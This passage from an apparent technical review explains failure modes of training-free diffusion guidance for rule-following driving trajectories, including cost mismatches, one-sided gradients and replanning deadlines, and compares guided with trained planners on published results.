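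Sampling can also end before a correct gradient has moved the trajectory far enough to satisfy the rule. For a person walking backwards past an obstacle, the obstacle part of the cost was 9.66 without guidance and 6.63 with a standard method. Shen and colleagues reduced it to 1.32 with a rule that takes longer steps where the gradient is small.

In July 2026, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold*, traced part of the problem to what the frozen network predicts. A network can predict the noise, the velocity or the clean data. In the first two cases, the program has to calculate the clean estimate from the prediction, which multiplies any prediction error by a factor that depends on the noise level t:

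| Noise level t | Network predicts noise, t/(1 − t) | Network predicts velocity, t | Network predicts clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 1 |

A network that predicts noise therefore gives the least reliable clean estimate early in sampling, when guidance sets the trajectory's overall shape. The factors in the table multiply different errors, so they don't by themselves show that predicting velocity is better than predicting clean data. Clean data can be easier to predict because realistic data usually vary in far fewer dimensions than noise, which varies in all of them.

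Lee and Lee trained three small networks that differed only in whether they predicted clean data, velocity or noise. The data lay close to two crossed lines, which the researchers embedded in spaces of up to 512 dimensions. Under strong guidance in 512 dimensions, 93.3% of samples from the clean-data network stayed close to the lines, compared with 21.5% for velocity and 0.5% for noise.

They then guided large image models towards 143 bird species and judged the results with a separate classifier. They compared the models at settings where this classifier recognised the requested species about equally often (26.6%), measuring how far the images differed from real photographs of the species. The distance was 32.9 for a model that predicts clean data, 34.7 for one that predicts velocity and 38.1 for one that predicts noise. With stronger guidance, the noise-predicting model had the higher recognition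 rate, 29.6% against 26.0%, but it repeated a few poses and dark backgrounds. These models also differed in architecture and size, so the controlled toy experiment is better evidence for the cause. The differences were smaller in a test on artistic style.

Both studies mainly concern images, and neither tested a driving model. The effect should be weaker for trajectories because they have fewer dimensions than images, although the noise-predicting network in the toy experiment failed at only 32 dimensions. At least one driving result is similar. Without its motion model, CTG kept close to the speed limit but drove far less realistically.

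### The gradient stays on the side where it starts

Suppose a truck has stopped in the road. Let y be the sideways position of the car's centre as it passes, measured in metres from the truck's centre, with positive values to the left. The car clears the truck if y is at least 2 metres to either side. The road is free on the left, but on the right the car crosses the road edge once y is below −1.5. A cost for both rules is

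C(y) = max(0, 2 − |y|)² + max(0, −1.5 − y)².

| Sideways position y | Cost | Direction of the push |
|---|---|---|
| +2.0 | 0 | None |
| +0.1 | 3.61 | Left |
| −0.1 | 3.61 | Right |
| −1.0 | 1.00 | Right |
| −1.75 | 0.125 | None |

A plan that starts slightly to the right of the truck's centre ends at −1.75 metres, where it overlaps both the truck and the road edge by 25 centimetres. The plan that breaks neither rule is 3.75 metres away, and the gradient steps would have to raise the cost to 4 before reaching it.

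Stronger guidance doesn't solve this. In the ideal guided distribution with γ = 40, a plan at +2 is about 150 times as likely as one at −1.75, if the frozen model generates both equally often. But a gradient sampler at the same strength holds the plan more firmly on whichever side it started. Random noise can still move the plan across early in sampling, but no longer can by the time a system such as G2DP applies its guidance.

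A convergence proof doesn't guarantee that the plan satisfies the rule either. In *Decoupling Training-Free Guided Diffusion by ADMM*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) keep two copies of a sample, update one with the model and the other with the cost gradient, and gradually make the copies agree. They prove that the result converges to a stationary point under smoothness assumptions. The bad plan at −1.75 would be such a point if the frozen model had no preference between nearby positions.

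In *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner*, Jeon, Min and Park (2025) analyse a reward with a narrow peak at the best solution and a broad peak at a worse one. If the peaks are bell-shaped and equally high, with widths of 1 and 3, then at a starting point 5 units from each, the reward's gradient toward the broad peak is about 7,000 times as large as its gradient toward the narrow one. Jeon and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, guidance from pure noise ends at the broad peak, while guidance from a lightly noised sample of the frozen model can reach the narrow one.

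Their planner uses this result in two stages. It first generates a varied set of plans by adding a force that pushes the plans apart. It then picks a random point on each plan, keeps the path up to that point, adds some noise to the rest and removes it again under guidance. The plan with the best score wins. In one test, a robot arm had to find the best place for its blocks, which had a narrow peak of reward, while a worse place had a broad one:

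| Method | Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| One guided sample | 31.1 |
| Best of several guided samples | 35.7 |
| First stage only | 35.5 |
| Both stages, without the force that separates plans | 66.6 |
| Both stages | 66.8 |

The second stage accounts for nearly all the gain, although Jeon and colleagues attribute it to the separating force. The force helped somewhat more in mazes with one hidden target, where it raised the average score from 40.1 to 43.7.

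Restarting from a point before the car pulls out could produce plans on both sides of the truck, but restarting after it pulls out could not. The tests used mazes and robots, with no traffic, and the researchers acknowledge that the method needs extra computation. A car that replans several times a second would also have to keep to the side it had chosen.

### The cost measures something other than the rule

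A guided trajectory can have zero cost and still break the rule if the cost and the rule measure different things. For example, CTG's collision cost uses the distance between vehicle centres, but whether vehicles collide depends on their outlines, so no single distance threshold works both for cars in the same lane and for cars side by side.

Three circles approximate a car's shape better. For a car 4.5 metres long and 2 metres wide, circles with a radius of 1.25 metres and centres 1.5 metres apart cover the whole outline. Cars side by side then need 2.5 metres between their centre lines, which normal lanes allow, and cars in the same lane need a gap of 1 metre between bumpers. Diffusion Planner instead measures the distance between outlines directly.

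Sometimes researchers choose a mismatched cost on purpose. In the maze test by Jeon and colleagues, the agent has to touch a hidden target once, so the correct measure is its smallest distance from the target. The gradient of a minimum reaches only one point on the path, so they guide with the sum of all distances instead. Consider two paths with five points each:

| Path | Distances from the target | Sum | Smallest distance |
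|---|---|---|---|
| Passes through the target | 10, 5, 0, 5, 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Stays nearby | 6, 4, 4, 4, 6 | 24 | 4 |

The sum gives a better score to the path that never reaches the target. Jeon and colleagues reduce this problem by using the correct measure to choose among the finished plans.

A cost can also miss what happens between time steps. The planner in Meng and Fan (2025), *Diverse Controllable Diffusion Policy with Signal Temporal Logic*, uses half-second steps, and a car at 15 m/s travels 7.5 metres in each one. The car could drive over a pedestrian between two steps even though its outline is 1.5 metres clear of the pedestrian at both, if its centre is 3.75 metres before the pedestrian at the first step and 3.75 metres beyond at the second.

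*Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Raman, Donzé and colleagues, 2017) leaves the relation between sampled and continuous time outside its scope. Requiring a margin at every sample is a simple way to keep a distance rule from being broken between samples. Every moment lies within half a time step of a sample, so if the distance can change by at most L metres per second, a margin of L·Δt/2 is enough, where Δt is the time step. At 15 m/s, this is 3.75 metres for half-second steps and 0.75 metres for steps of a tenth of a second.

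Checking a plan against sampled futures leaves a similar gap, because traffic may do something that no sample contained. Wu and Lyu (2026), in *Scenario MPC with STL Specifications and Pareto-Based Feasibility Repair*, therefore test each finished plan on M new samples of what the other vehicles might do. If the plan satisfies every rule in all of them, its probability of a violation is at most ε with confidence 1 − β, provided that

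M ≥ log(1/β) / (−log(1 − ε)).

For 95% confidence, a limit of 1% requires 299 samples and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. The limit holds only if the samples come from the same distribution as real traffic. It also applies to one fixed plan, so a planner would have to repeat the test every time it replans.

### Every plan meets the deadline and the car never does

Suppose a car driving at 10 m/s has to stop within five seconds and makes a new plan every half second, as CTG does. With times in seconds, the formula is

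◊[0,5] (v < 0.5).

The first plan cruises for 2.5 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², which satisfies the formula. The car carries out only the first half second, which is all cruising. If the planner then applies the same formula from the new starting time, the car has five seconds again and the same plan is still acceptable. If this repeats every time the planner replans, the car never brakes, even though every plan satisfies the formula.

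| Time of planning (s) | Stop due if the deadline restarts (s) | Stop due if the deadline carries over (s) | Cruising time left if it carries over (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 6.5 | 5 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 0, so braking must begin |

A rule such as "always below 15 m/s" doesn't have this problem, because if the whole plan obeys it, so does each half second that the car carries out. But a plan can satisfy an "eventually" rule by putting the required action in the part that the car never carries out.

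Researchers in model predictive control, where a controller repeatedly optimises a plan and executes only its beginning, have dealt with this problem in different ways. The controller in *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics* (2019) solves the formula again from each new state. According to the paper, the formula then holds from every time step if a solution always exists. The stopping example contradicts this, because a compliant plan exists at every step and the car still never stops. An objective that rewards early stopping would help in practice.

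The controller in *Robust Temporal Logic Model Predictive Control* (2015) must also satisfy the formula from earlier starting times, and a theorem extends the result to closed loop. Raman and colleagues likewise keep past values and earlier constraints in the optimisation. If a car is ordered to stop within five seconds and is still moving after two, the optimisation includes this history, so the new plan must stop the car within the remaining three.

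In *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Time Interval Decomposition*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) shorten the remaining time at each replan. They also split a long task into consecutive parts and require each part to end in a state from which the car can still complete the next. For example, a car that must stop and then reach a junction by a certain time may not stop so late that it can't reach the junction in time.

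A guided planner could do the same by joining the recorded path to the planned one and computing the robustness of the combined path. The gradient would then change only the planned part. The plan must also be long enough to include the deadline. Raman and colleagues find the necessary length by adding the upper time limits of nested operators, so □[0,10] ◊[1,6] φ needs 16 seconds. Three-second plans like G2DP's are too short to show that a car will stop within five seconds, so they would need an intermediate target, such as a lower speed after three seconds.

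Even if the deadline is carried over, the car may miss it because guidance is too weak. A car still driving at 10 m/s one second before the deadline would have to brake at 10 m/s² to stop in time, which is harder than an ordinary car can brake. Once the deadline has passed, the robustness depends only on recorded speeds, so its gradient is zero and guidance no longer pushes the car to brake. The developer therefore needs a separate rule for a missed deadline.

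Wu and Lyu relax rules that have become impossible to satisfy, up to a fixed limit. A required distance of 2 might shrink to 1, but no further. Among the relaxed plans, they look for one that doesn't shift the risk to others, for example by braking so hard that the car behind can't stop. They relax distances rather than times because they don't want to suspend a rule even briefly. In the stopping example, their method might let the car roll at 2 m/s when the deadline arrives, but it would not extend the deadline.

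### When training on the rules does better

If developers know the rules in advance, they can also teach them to the model. Meng and Fan write a formula with adjustable parameters for speed, distance to other vehicles and position in the lane. They set the parameters for each recording so that the recorded driver only just satisfies the formula. For each scene, an optimiser then creates up to 64 trajectories each for keeping the lane, changing left and changing right. A diffusion model learns from these trajectories and receives the parameters as input. A second network corrects the model's output whenever a trajectory violates the formula.

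Labelling the manoeuvres took a student four days, and creating the data and training the networks took another 13 hours on one graphics processor. A user can then change the parameters without retraining. In a roundabout scene, the car waited for the traffic to clear when its speed limit was 1 m/s but joined the queue when the limit was 6 m/s.

The rule-following examples were not enough on their own. An ordinary diffusion model satisfied the formula in 7.8% of its trajectories when trained on the original recordings and in 5.0% when trained on the new data. Most of the improvement came from the correcting network, which raised the share for Meng and Fan's model from 7.8% to 44.2%. The share was 57.3% when they trained this network on robustness alone, without rewarding variety.

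Meng and Fan compared their policy with their own implementation of CTG, first on single plans and then in 26 difficult closed-loop trials:

| Measure | CTG | Trained policy | Trained policy with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant trajectories, single plans | 26.7% | 44.2% | 54.4% |
| Compliant trajectories, closed loop | 70.4% | 44.8% | 76.3% |
| Trials with a collision | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Trials in which the car left its lane | 0 | 4 | 0 |
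| Time per plan, closed loop | 9.28 s | 0.055 s | 0.379 s |

The trained policy did better than CTG on single plans but worse in closed loop. Meng and Fan expect it to break rules in unfamiliar situations, whereas guidance evaluates the formula in whatever situation the car has reached. Adding guidance to the policy gave the best closed-loop result, although it beat CTG on collisions by only one trial. The guided policy is also about 24 times as fast as CTG, mainly because Meng and Fan guide only the last five sampling steps. They did not test CTG with the same restriction, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the speed depends on the training.

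Even in closed loop, the compliance figures are based on the generated plans, not the path the car drove. The lane-change formula allows ten seconds from the time of each plan, and the car replans every half second, so it could postpone its lane change indefinitely and still score 100%. Training on the formula wouldn't fix this, because the formula sets no deadline that carries over from one plan to the next.

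Training has the clearest advantage over guidance when the rule is fixed and there is little time to plan. In a separate test, simulated pedestrians had to reach a goal without colliding with a robot. Meng and Fan trained TrafficSim with a penalty for breaking the rule. It complied in 96.6% of its trajectories and took 0.002 seconds, while CTG complied in 66.5% and took 16 seconds. TrafficSim's trajectories covered less than half the area of CTG's, which matters mainly for a simulator.
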